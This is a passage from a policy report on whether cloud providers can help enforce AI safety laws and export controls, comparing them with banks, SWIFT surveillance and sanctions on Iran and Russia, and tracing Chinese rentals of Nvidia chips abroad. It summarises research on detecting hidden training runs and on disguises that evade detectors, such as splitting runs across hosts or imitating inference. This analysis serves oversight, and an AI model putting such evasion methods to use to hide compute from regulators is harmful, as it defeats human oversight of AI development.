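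Neoclouds hold fewer shares in AI developers than the large providers do, but depend on them more. Cape Fear Advisors measured the yearly value of Anthropic's contracts against each supplier's revenue. The contracts equaled between 1.5 and 4.1 percent of revenue for Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet. They equaled 39 percent for Akamai, 63 percent for SpaceX, and about 23 times revenue for Nscale, which is still small. CoreWeave got 72 percent of its 2025 revenue from one customer, almost certainly Microsoft. Neoclouds also spend far more cash than they earn, as Gibson reports, so many could not survive losing their main tenant. Bank regulators limit how much a bank may lend to a single borrower, partly to keep it from depending on that borrower's survival, but cloud companies face no such limit.

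A regulator would also struggle to find out which companies host which developers. Cape Fear Advisors identified eighteen relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, but both sides named each other in their filings in only four. Alphabet calls its customer "a private company", and Anthropic's prospectus does not mention Akamai. When Microsoft rents machines from neoclouds and rents them on to its own customers, even the company that owns the chips may not know which developer is using them.

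## What banks and cloud providers can see

A company can help enforce a rule only if its records contain some sign that a customer has broken it. Banks have an advantage over cloud providers because a payment instruction has to name the sender, the recipient, their banks and the amount, while a cloud provider can run a job without being told what it is for. Finance is therefore a favorable case for testing how much a government can learn from private firms, and the results there are mixed.

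### How the Treasury obtained SWIFT's messages

Soon after the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began subpoenaing SWIFT for records of payment messages, in an operation it called the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. SWIFT is a Belgian company, but it stored every message on two identical servers, one in Europe and one in the United States. The message for a payment from Lyon to Munich therefore came within reach of American law as soon as SWIFT copied it to the US server.

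The Treasury's programme for obtaining SWIFT data stayed secret until 23 June 2006, when The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and the Los Angeles Times described it. According to The New York Times, the programme had helped lead to the capture of Hambali, the suspected organiser of the 2002 Bali bombing. SWIFT replied that it had obeyed valid subpoenas and had received assurances about how the Treasury would use and protect the data. Days later, the press reported that Belgium's central bank had known about the programme since 2002.

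In September 2006 the Belgian government declared that SWIFT had breached Belgian and European privacy law. The EU's national data-protection regulators, acting together as the Article 29 Working Party, agreed in November and told SWIFT and the banks to comply without delay. American law gave bank customers much less protection. The Supreme Court had ruled in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that they had no constitutional right to privacy in records held by their bank. Cloud customers have somewhat more protection under the Stored Communications Act, which the Center for Democracy & Technology cited in opposing the 2024 customer-identification proposal.

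The programme continued, and its legal basis changed only when SWIFT rebuilt its network. From 1 January 2010 SWIFT processed messages in separate European and American zones, and a subpoena in the United States no longer produced the European ones. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) recounts that Washington and the EU then negotiated terms to keep the data flowing. The European Parliament refused its consent to a first version and accepted a revised one in July 2010. The final text, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (2010), contains these main safeguards:

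- The Treasury must justify each request, keep it as narrow as possible and leave out payments within the Single Euro Payments Area. It sends a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency, and the request becomes binding in Europe only after Europol has checked it.
- Analysts may search the data only to fight terrorism and its financing. They need prior evidence linking the subject of the search to terrorism, and they must log every search. The agreement rules out data mining and automated profiling.
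- The Treasury must store the data apart from its other databases and delete, within five years, whatever its searches have not extracted.
- Independent overseers, including one appointed by the European Commission, can examine searches as they happen and block any that break these rules.

The Treasury still received the messages in bulk and searched them in Washington, and Europe's data-protection supervisor doubted that this was necessary. The agreement also covers only one route to the data. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, alleged that the agency was undermining the agreement. The European Parliament called for its suspension in a non-binding vote, but it stayed in force.

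The EU could bargain in 2010 because the messages were by then stored on its territory. It would have less leverage over the records of American cloud companies, which US authorities can demand under the CLOUD Act even when the records are stored in Europe. The safeguards could still serve as a model. For example, a clause restricting each search to one purpose could let a safety regulator see a provider's records without opening them to the officials who run export controls.

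### How much crime the surveillance caught

European authorities have increasingly used the programme. The European Commission counted 508 requests for searches between December 2018 and November 2021, compared with 15 in the six months covered by its first review. The Treasury's replies contained 47,845 leads, and 202 searches found nothing. The Commission considers the programme a key instrument and cites investigations of foreign fighters returning from Syria and of a terrorist attack in Vienna. Much of the evidence consists of cases the Treasury provided, some of them secret. A lead may be only a name or an account number, so the number of leads does not show how many plots the programme stopped.

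All these searches start from a suspect. To find criminals nobody suspects yet, governments rely on banks. An American bank must file a suspicious-activity report with the Treasury's FinCEN bureau when it suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves criminal money or has no apparent lawful purpose. Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal year 2023.

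Investigators seem to follow up only a small share of the reports banks file about suspicious activity. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions and found that police or prosecutors contacted the typical bank about only 4 percent or so of its reports. The true share is probably higher, because investigators can search FinCEN's database of reports without contacting the bank. Europol estimated in 2017 that authorities in the EU investigated about 10 percent of reports further. Britain and the Netherlands, which have unusual reporting rules, supplied around two thirds of all EU reports, so the average is a poor guide to other countries. Banks also file many reports mainly to protect themselves.

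Estimates of how much criminal money governments recover are lower still. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime calculated in 2011 that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities worldwide seized or froze less than 1 percent of such money, probably around 0.2 percent. Europol later put confiscations in the EU at about 1.1 percent of criminal proceeds. Nobody can observe the total, so both estimates depend on guesses about the size of drug markets and other illegal trades. Even if the UN's total were four times too high, though, the share would be only 0.8 percent. The larger weakness is that seizures do not measure deterrence, since some criminals may have given up, or paid more to launder their money, because banks were watching.

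Cloud providers should have an easier search than banks, because few companies rent ten thousand chips at once, whereas banks have to look for crime among billions of ordinary payments. A safety regulator could work from a short list of large customers, more like a Treasury analyst investigating a named suspect than a bank clerk reading alerts. But a payment record at least identifies the two parties to the deal. A host's record of a training run contains much less about the model, which is what safety laws regulate.

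### What a host records

Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small cloud providers, and interviewed six of the providers, to find out what data they hold. They sorted the technical data by how close it comes to the customer's work. They call a single server a node and a single computing job a workload.

| Level | What the provider can record | What it can learn from this | Does it have the data? | Can the customer distort it? |
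|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Electricity use, traffic between servers | Which machines share a job, and probably what kind of job it is | Yes | Yes, usually by slowing the job |
| Node | How busy the chips and their memory are | A closer count of operations and better evidence of the kind of job | Some providers do | Yes, usually by slowing the job |
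| Workload | Code, training data and settings | What the customer is building and how | No, by design | Not applicable |

Billing data is the most trustworthy because the provider creates it. A customer can lie about its name and plans, but not about how many chips the provider has switched on for it. The provider also has other clues that take little effort to collect. It knows which servers it has joined with fast links, and servers without such links are ill suited to training one large model together. It also meters traffic to and from the internet. A training run exchanges little data with the outside world, whereas a chatbot constantly receives questions and sends answers.

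Heim and colleagues distinguish two methods of compute accounting. A theoretical estimate uses billing data and an assumption about what share of the chips' peak speed the customer achieves. An empirical estimate uses measurements, such as counters inside the chips, traffic to and from their memory, or electricity use. The difference matters most near a legal threshold. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 29 days. At full speed, the chips could perform 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the provider assumes that the customer achieves 40 percent of this, the total is 10²⁵, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. If it assumes 30 percent, the total is 7.5 × 10²⁴, and the customer appears to be well below that level. A regulator would have to set the assumption in advance or require measurements.

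Neither method shows what the operations were for. To find out, the provider needs workload classification, which means judging from usage data what kind of job a customer is running.

### Telling training from other work

When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, the best evidence on classifying computing jobs came from a public collection of more than 3,000 jobs recorded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Classifiers that other researchers trained on it could sort AI jobs into ten types of model with 95 percent accuracy. In such studies, the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, with standard software on a few kinds of machine, so classifying jobs in a commercial data centre would be harder. Nobody had tried to disguise the jobs, either. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still found no systematic test of classification against deliberate disguise, but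 three experiments have since provided such tests.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) is the broadest study of whether chip readings can reveal AI training. The study used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. A classifier built from about 1,400 runs on nine kinds of chip separated training from other jobs with 98.2 percent accuracy. It caught 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other jobs.

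Because most large jobs are innocent, even that low false-alarm rate would make most alarms false. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 jobs that customers have declared to be inference, and ten of them are really training. The classifier would catch nearly all ten and flag about 30 honest customers, so three out of four alarms would be false. The provider could set the classifier to demand stronger evidence, but it would then miss more training. It could also ask each of the 40 flagged customers for an explanation, whereas a bank with millions of account holders can't do that for everyone it flags.

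Rahman and Tajdari then took turns disguising AI training and trying to detect it for five rounds. They disguised it by slowing the chips, mixing it with inference and imitating cryptocurrency mining. At first, a classifier that had not been trained on any disguises caught as few as 6 percent of the runs that used some of the simplest ones. It improved with each disguise it was trained on. To measure how well it detected unfamiliar disguises, they left one type at a time out of its training and tested it on that type. Average accuracy was 92 percent across all twenty types, and detection was almost perfect when the AI training ran on several chips at once. Detection fell to between 43 and 87 percent against the hardest disguises, which came from an evader who had studied the classifier.

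Training a model is hard to hide because it takes more computation than using one to answer questions. Answering questions requires only a forward pass through the model, while training also requires a backward pass to calculate how to change the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. An evader can spread out the extra computation or mask it with other jobs, but cannot train the model without it.

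The readings are only as reliable as the software that delivers them. A customer with access to part of a provider's server cannot easily fake them, but the owner of the machines can. If a developer trains on machines owned by its own corporate group, a regulator would need chips that protect their readings from tampering or a sensor that the company does not control.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested such a sensor in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamping a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and measuring the current ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models absent from its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights. They also tested four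 ways of disguising training, each time using a classifier trained on the other three. Detection was at least 99 percent for three of the disguises. The fourth changed only a small part of a model's weights and hid those changes among long stretches of inference, which reduced detection to between 48 and 88 percent, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the power dip raised this to at least 98 percent.

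That fourth disguise suits fine-tuning better than training a new model, because most of the weights stay frozen. It could still matter legally, since California and New York count fine-tuning towards their thresholds. The experiment's main limitation is that it attached probes to a single chip, which no one will do for a hundred thousand chips.

A meter on the building's supply cable would be more practical. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, worked out how it could detect a training run. During training, thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's electricity use rises and falls in a rhythm. Inference has no steady rhythm because requests arrive and finish at random. The training rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a link gets congested, so the researchers track it with a method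 physicists use to search for gravitational waves. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. In simulations, this method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute observations.

There are 288 such observations in a day, so an innocent site would set off about three alarms daily. To reduce these, Kimpson and colleagues also combine the observations from a whole day, which cuts false alarms to 0.1 percent. Only one of eight disguises worked for long. An operator who made the amount of work vary extremely from cycle to cycle could hide up to 73 percent of the observations, but a day's data still exposed at least 87 percent of the runs. Any other machinery with a similar rhythm would also trip the alarm. All these results come from a mathematical model of a data centre's power use, so a trial at a working data centre would be a much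 stronger test.

In the experiments, disguising a training run made it less efficient. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, a developer using the extreme disguise needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to get an equally good model. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours on H100s at 40 percent of peak speed. If the effects were the same at that scale, which nobody has shown, the disguised run would take roughly 10 to 26 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the disguise would add between about $5 million and $37 million. New York's largest fine is $3 million, and its threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the size of this run. Paying the fine would therefore cost less than hiding, and hiding would make financial sense only for a developer that otherwise expected to lose its compute.

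Honest developers may cause providers more trouble than dishonest ones, because training is changing. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program grades them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. Writing the answers is inference, and it uses much of the compute. California's law counts reinforcement learning towards its threshold, but a provider would see a mixture of training and inference that resembles one of the tested disguises. The provider might correctly label the job as training and still not know how many of the operations the law counts.

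### A training run split among four hosts

The classifiers judge one site or one chip at a time, so a developer can also escape notice by dividing the work. Suppose it trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP over 29 days, using 2,500 H100s at each of four providers instead of 10,000 at one. Each provider would accurately record about 1.7 million chip-hours, or 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a quarter of the European threshold, at which the law presumes a run to be dangerous, and below the 50 percent at which Egan and Heim would send a first warning.

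Watching the rate of use, as Heim and colleagues propose, would expose a developer that used all 10,000 chips at one provider for a week and then moved to the next. It would not expose a developer that used all four sites at the same time, because the rate at each would also be only a quarter of the total.

Parallel sites have to exchange results, and until recently that tied a training run to one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that newer methods let each site work alone for long periods between exchanges. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised once every 38 minutes. A provider might notice large transfers to the same few addresses at regular intervals. For a model with 400 billion weights of two bytes each, every site would send 800 gigabytes per exchange. At INTELLECT-1's interval, that averages about 2.8 gigabits a second, which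 is ordinary traffic for a data centre. The developer can also lengthen the intervals to make the pattern harder to spot. Detection would be difficult unless providers share information, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*.

Rahman and Tajdari point out that the whole defence against split runs depends on every host classifying its workloads reliably. If the developer disguises the work at one of the four sites as inference, the shared totals for training no longer add up to 10²⁵.

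When customers split cash deposits among banks, the banks' reports all go to FinCEN, which can combine them. No agency collects cloud providers' records in this way. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes twice-yearly totals, but these would expose a training run split among providers only after it had finished.

A rule about the size of a rental would work better here than a rule about total operations. The export rule of November 2026 applies from about 760 H100s, so the rental at each of the four hosts would be far above its limit. A customer at that limit needs over a year to reach 10²⁵ operations, so a developer that stayed below it would have to use 14 hosts to finish in a month. But the export rule covers only companies from listed countries, so a safety regulator would learn nothing from it about an American or French developer. A safety law could borrow the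 measure and make hosts report every customer above a similar size. The regulator would then have a much longer list of customers than the handful Egan and Heim had in mind, and most of them would be doing nothing that the safety laws regulate. Egan and Heim also suggest that a government team could investigate large customers itself and make spot checks, which would be one way to handle such a list.

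### Confidential computing

To learn more than a customer's identity and scale of use, a cloud provider would have to look at the customer's code and data, which contracts generally forbid. Confidential computing may offer a way around this problem. The main chip makers now build a sealed area into some of their processors, including Nvidia's H100, where data stays encrypted in memory so that the provider's staff cannot read it even though they control the server. Customers buy the service because it hides their work from the provider.

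The customer needs some assurance that the sealed area is genuine before it sends any secrets. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software in that area, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records. If they match, the customer knows which program is running and that nobody has tampered with it.

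A regulator could use the same signature. Suppose the law requires a developer to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. The developer loads the model and the official test into the sealed area, and the chip signs a statement with the fingerprints of both and the score. The regulator learns the result without seeing the model's weights. If the developer later serves the model to the public from a sealed area too, the regulator can compare fingerprints to confirm that it is the model that was tested. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers could prove such facts either to the provider or directly to the government. They might also prove which data they used in training, although the method Heim and colleagues cite for this still exposes sensitive data to the person checking.

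Even if these techniques work in commercial use, the signed statement covers only what happened inside the sealed area. It cannot show that the developer trained no other model elsewhere, or that the test was a good one. The techniques also need the developer's participation, which a law would have to make compulsory.

The owner of the machine has another advantage, because it can open the case and tamper with the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that no chip will be completely tamper-proof. It recommends designs that let an inspector see when somebody has tampered with a chip, which is roughly how international nuclear inspectors work. Checking for tampering would suit Google's or Meta's own data centres better than relying on chips to be tamper-proof.

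### Which safety duties a host could check

Set against the safety laws in Europe, California and New York, a host's data goes only so far:

| Developer's duty | What a host could check now | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the European Commission of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Who the customer is, how much compute it used, and whether it has a notice | Compute from other hosts, and how much went into one model |
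| File a disclosure statement in New York, or publish a safety framework | Whether the document exists | Whether it is true |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure | The building, firmware and network, which the host runs | The developer's own staff and software |
| Evaluate the model | Nothing without the developer's help | Whether the developer ran the tests, and how well |
| Reduce the model's risks and follow the framework | Nothing on rented machines | Safeguards, staff decisions and use inside the company |
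| Report serious incidents | Very little | Nearly all incidents |

A cloud provider can find out whether the law applies to a developer much more easily than whether the developer obeys it. It cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one that has filed the same papers, because both would use the same chips in much the same way.

A host that also sells access to a finished model handles each request and answer, so it could test whether the model refuses dangerous requests. But none of the current thresholds counts inference, as *Beyond Training* points out, and reading individual requests intrudes far more on users' privacy than counting chip-hours does. Such a check would also miss a developer that keeps its most capable model for internal use.

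Cloud providers' records may be most useful after something has gone wrong. If investigators recover a dangerous model that nobody has reported, they can ask every provider which customers had enough chips at the right time. Like Treasury officials searching SWIFT's data, they would start from a suspicion and would have to guess little about what a job was for. They would need old records, because a developer may release a model long after training it. The seven years of record keeping in California's vetoed SB 1047 would suit this better than the 2024 federal proposal's two years after an account closes.

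## Cut-offs and how targets get round them

The proposals rely on withdrawing service once a host or a regulator has found a breach. How much that hurts the target depends on whether it can find a replacement service. Iran and Russia are the two largest economies that governments have tried to shut out of the main payment networks. The closest equivalent in compute is Chinese AI companies, which American export controls are meant to deprive of advanced chips.

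### Iran, 2012 and 2018

In March 2012 the EU banned financial messaging companies from serving the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected about 30 institutions within days. Iranian institutions had used the network about two million times in 2010.

Other measures came at almost the same time. A US law of December 2011 exposed foreign banks to penalties if they handled oil payments for Iran's central bank. From July 2012 the EU stopped buying Iranian oil and insuring the tankers that carried it. Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. The rial lost more than half its market value in two years, and the Congressional Research Service estimated that output fell 9 percent over the two years to March 2014. Countries that still bought the oil had to hold the payments in local accounts, where Iran could spend them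 only on local goods. By 2015 Iran had more than $100 billion abroad that it could not freely use.

These figures cannot show the effect of losing SWIFT on its own, because everything happened within about seven months. Longer studies have the same problem. The economists Laudati and Pesaran measured the intensity of all sanctions together by how often newspapers wrote about them, and estimated that without sanctions Iran's economy would have grown by 4 to 5 percent a year between 1989 and 2020, instead of 3 percent.

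The effects of the second cut-off are easier to tell apart, because the measures came one at a time. SWIFT had reconnected the banks in 2016, after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme. Donald Trump withdrew from that agreement in May 2018 and gave oil buyers and banks until November to stop dealing with Iran. By October, Iran's exports had already fallen by roughly a third. SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks in November, when the American sanctions took effect, but the United States let eight countries keep buying Iranian oil for another six months. Exports fell furthest after those waivers ended in May 2019, to well under a million barrels a day. The timing suggests that the threat to buyers and their banks mattered more than the loss of SWIFT messaging.

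No European law required SWIFT to cut off some Iranian banks in 2018. The EU opposed the American sanctions and had forbidden European companies to comply with them. SWIFT called its decision regrettable and said it was protecting the stability of the financial system.

Both rounds did great economic damage, but their purpose was to restrain Iran's nuclear programme. Iran roughly doubled its installed centrifuges between early 2012 and late 2013, then accepted limits on them. After the second round it broke those limits, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Lost output is therefore a poor measure of whether a cut-off works.

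### Russia since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU had SWIFT disconnect seven Russian banks in March and three more in June, including Sberbank, the country's largest. Western governments also froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. The EU left Gazprombank connected because European countries used it to pay for gas.

The rouble lost nearly half its value within weeks, then recovered by May, helped by capital controls and high energy prices. The economy shrank by a little over 1 percent in 2022, compared with the 8.5 percent the International Monetary Fund had forecast that April, and then grew by about 4 percent in each of the next two years, driven by military spending. Because the sanctions spared most energy exports at first, the Russian case is evidence of what a partial cut-off can do, but little guide to the effects of a complete one.

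Cutting only some banks off from SWIFT helped researchers isolate the effect of exclusion. Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch, in a 2022 paper for Germany's central bank, examined payments to and from individual Russian bank accounts in TARGET2, the system that settled large payments in euros. They compared accounts under different sanctions before and after each measure. Sanctions reduced payments considerably, and exclusion from SWIFT had the largest effect of any measure.

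That result holds for a bank but may not hold for a country. If a Russian importer moves its account from a disconnected bank to one that still has SWIFT, the first bank loses a payment but Russia loses nothing. Similarly, a cloud provider that closed an account would see a clear drop in that customer's use, even if the customer moved to another provider.

### The routes round a cut-off

A sanctioned country's most useful partners are countries that do not share the aim of the sanctions. The economist Haidar studied Iranian customs records and found that about two thirds of the non-oil exports that appeared lost to sanctions in 2008 had been redirected to other countries. Exporters had to lower their prices to do this.

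Russia replaced Western suppliers in much the same way, through traders in China, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia, and the controls raised the prices it paid more than they reduced its imports. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of the goods its army most needed were only 10 percent lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the controls. But the Bank of Finland's research institute found that Chinese exporters raised their prices for controlled goods by 87 percent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, and by 9 percent for buyers elsewhere.

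Front companies let a target keep using the hub itself. In 2025 the US Treasury's FinCEN bureau reported that about $9 billion of suspected Iranian "shadow banking" passed through American correspondent accounts in 2024, mostly for companies in places such as Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates. The New York banks processed the payments without recognising who was behind them. The total covers only what banks later reported, so the true figure is probably higher.

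Targets can avoid New York altogether by trading in currencies other than the dollar. Before the invasion of Ukraine, foreign buyers paid for almost nine tenths of Russia's exports in dollars, euros and other Western currencies. By the end of 2023 that share had fallen to about a quarter, and most of the rest was in yuan and roubles. This works well only with partners that sell what the target wants to buy. In 2023 Russia's foreign minister complained that the country had accumulated billions of Indian rupees it could not use, much as Iran's oil money had been trapped earlier.

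Cryptocurrency was a minor route round sanctions until recently. The analytics firm Chainalysis calculated that sanctioned people, companies and countries received $15.8 billion of it in 2024. In 2025, transfers of a token backed by roubles at a sanctioned Russian bank passed $90 billion in under a year. That total includes the same tokens each time they change hands, so it cannot be compared directly with Russia's foreign trade in goods, which is worth about $700 billion a year. Even so, a route can grow quickly once a state-backed bank supports it.

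### Secondary sanctions

Ordinary, or primary, sanctions bind American companies and payments that pass through the United States. Secondary sanctions threaten foreign companies for dealings that have no American connection. For example, Turkish law allows a Turkish bank to serve a Russian arms maker, but if it does, Washington can close the bank's correspondent account in New York and cut off its access to dollars.

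In December 2023 the United States threatened to cut off from its financial system any foreign bank that handled significant payments for Russia's military industry, and it widened the threat in June 2024. Within weeks of the first threat, banks in Turkey, China and the Gulf began to refuse or delay Russian payments. Turkey's exports to Russia fell by about a third in the first quarter of 2024 compared with a year earlier, and China's fell by about 16 percent in March. Within a year traders had got round most of the restrictions by using smaller banks and paid agents, at fees that news reports put at several percent of each payment. China's exports to Russia for the whole of 2024 were about 4 percent higher than in 2023.

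The threat of a cut-off fails against a company that does not need the hub. In July 2012 the United States cut off China's Bank of Kunlun from the US financial system for serving Iranian banks. Kunlun had little dollar business to lose, and it became the main channel for Chinese payments to Iran. China's larger banks, which had much more of it to lose, could leave the Iranian payments to Kunlun.

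### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could lawfully get round American controls on selling chips to China by renting the chips elsewhere. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called cloud access a "path of least resistance" for companies that could not buy the hardware. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

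Carnegie thinks Chinese companies probably rented chips in the United States too, but less often, because they knew the US government could gather intelligence more easily there. If so, a government's power to watch a hub drives some customers away before the government cuts anyone off.

Nobody outside the industry knows how much compute these companies rented. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says that providers do not publish the figure or, as far as its author knows, give it to the US government. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency began mapping the rentals in August 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model.

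Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* reports that the Chinese company INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. Larger deals went through Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of its creation, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Dubitsky's *Nvidia* (2026), a commentary hostile to the chipmaker, cites a Bloomberg analysis of customs records that traced about 136,000 accelerators, worth at least $4.6 billion, to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary.

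The fullest account of the business comes from Reuters, which reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports the findings. The contracts came to US$13.3 billion (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). In one, an Alibaba subsidiary called Apex Enterprise Solutions ordered 440 Blackwell systems for $1.52 billion, and in another it paid a $2.12 billion deposit for 615 systems. Both contracts extended an agreement to supply computing power from data centres outside China.

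Judging by their price of about $3.5 million each, the systems were probably full racks of 72 chips. The table below assumes this and shows how long each group of chips would take to reach the safety laws' thresholds if one developer ran them all together at 40 percent of peak speed. The range for Megaspeed's imports reflects uncertainty about the mix of chips.

| Chips | H100 equivalents | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP (EU presumption of systemic risk) | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP (California and New York) |
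|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech's rental | About 5,800 | 7 weeks | 17 months |
| Apex's order for 440 systems | About 80,000 | 4 days | 5 weeks |
| Megaspeed's Malaysian imports | 136,000 to 340,000 | 1 to 2 days | 9 to 22 days |

A start-up therefore rented enough computing power in Indonesia to train a model that the EU would presume dangerous. The deals through Megaspeed were similar in scale to those of a leading American lab.

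### Smuggled chips

Megaspeed is accused of involvement in both renting chips abroad, which leaves them outside China, and smuggling them into the country, which is illegal. The documents Reuters reviewed do not show any hardware reaching China, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. But Bloomberg reports that two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the Malaysian authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary sent hardware on to other countries, and that Singapore has charged an executive over the purchase of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips.

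*Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) found that Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets by 2024. Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex on 23 November 2026 over concerns that they might divert equipment to unauthorised users. Alibaba disputes this. When it was blacklisted, Megaspeed was about three years old and had already filled its data centres. Blacklisting can be slow compared with the four days Megaspeed needed to become an approved buyer.

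*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip supply chain research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the largest estimate of the trade, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China. If that figure covers the servers' whole power draw, it equals roughly one to two million H100s, or 5 to 10 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at that time.

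SemiAnalysis bases the figure on a private model that it sells to subscribers, so outsiders cannot check it. Its public evidence consists of trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there. Much of the gap has an innocent explanation, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures but not in Taiwan's. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China.

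Nanos and colleagues identify AI servers by price. They report that servers arriving from Indonesia and Malaysia in 2026 cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and argue that only AI servers cost that much. They count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 each, that would be about 27,000 servers, or some 220,000 accelerators at the usual eight per server. This is decent evidence of a large trade, though a customs average cannot prove what was in any one shipment. Nanos and colleagues also believe chips re-exported from the United States are the largest source.

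### The first weeks of the November rule

Anticipating the new rule, some Chinese companies were asking data-centre operators to reserve capacity abroad a week before it took effect, according to three unnamed people cited in a Reuters report that Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarises. Advance notice gives a target time to stock up, which may be one reason the Commerce Department skipped the usual consultation.

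Resistance within the government also delayed the rule. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had pushed for months for action on Megaspeed while the Commerce Department stood in the way. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied the president to keep the controls loose. Huang resigned in November in a scandal over his links to Megaspeed, and the company reinstated him 11 days later. The speed of enforcement depends on the officials in charge, and in this case the main seller of the chips was lobbying them.

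The rule affected suppliers first. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver servers already on order. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put related loans on hold. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or operators had delayed or cancelled, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

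These companies reacted much as Turkish and Chinese banks did in 2024, and for the same reason, because one forbidden customer was not worth the risk. The figures cover barely two weeks, though, and the total mixes delays with cancellations. Operators that already served Chinese companies have until mid-February to get a licence, so by early December the rule had mostly stopped new capacity and had not yet shut down much existing capacity. An earlier tightening in 2026 required licences for chips going to Chinese-owned companies outside China, but NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it did not require data centres to stop using or servicing chips already installed.

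AIAIAI.FYI relays a SemiAnalysis prediction that Chinese developers may train models at home and run them in foreign data centres. They may also build or rent data centres in the United States, which Nanos and colleagues say remains legal. The choice matters to Washington because it can inspect a data centre in Texas but can learn very little about one in Inner Mongolia.

Training at home takes longer. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek delayed training its next model because it was using Huawei chips. Asia Times quotes Chinese commentators who expected tighter enforcement to do serious short-term harm to Chinese data centres in Southeast Asia, after which companies would find other ways to get the chips. Russian imports followed a similar pattern in 2024.

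A week before the rule, Patel and colleagues (2026) argued in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that the old arrangement had served American interests better than a ban would. While Chinese labs rented chips abroad, the United States could monitor their work and cut them off "almost instantly". That overstates the monitoring, given how little anyone knew about the total amount of computing they rented. But the argument about cutting them off, which Heim and Egan also make, is sound, because nobody can cut off a customer again once a cut-off has driven it to its own hardware.

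### Training spread over several sites

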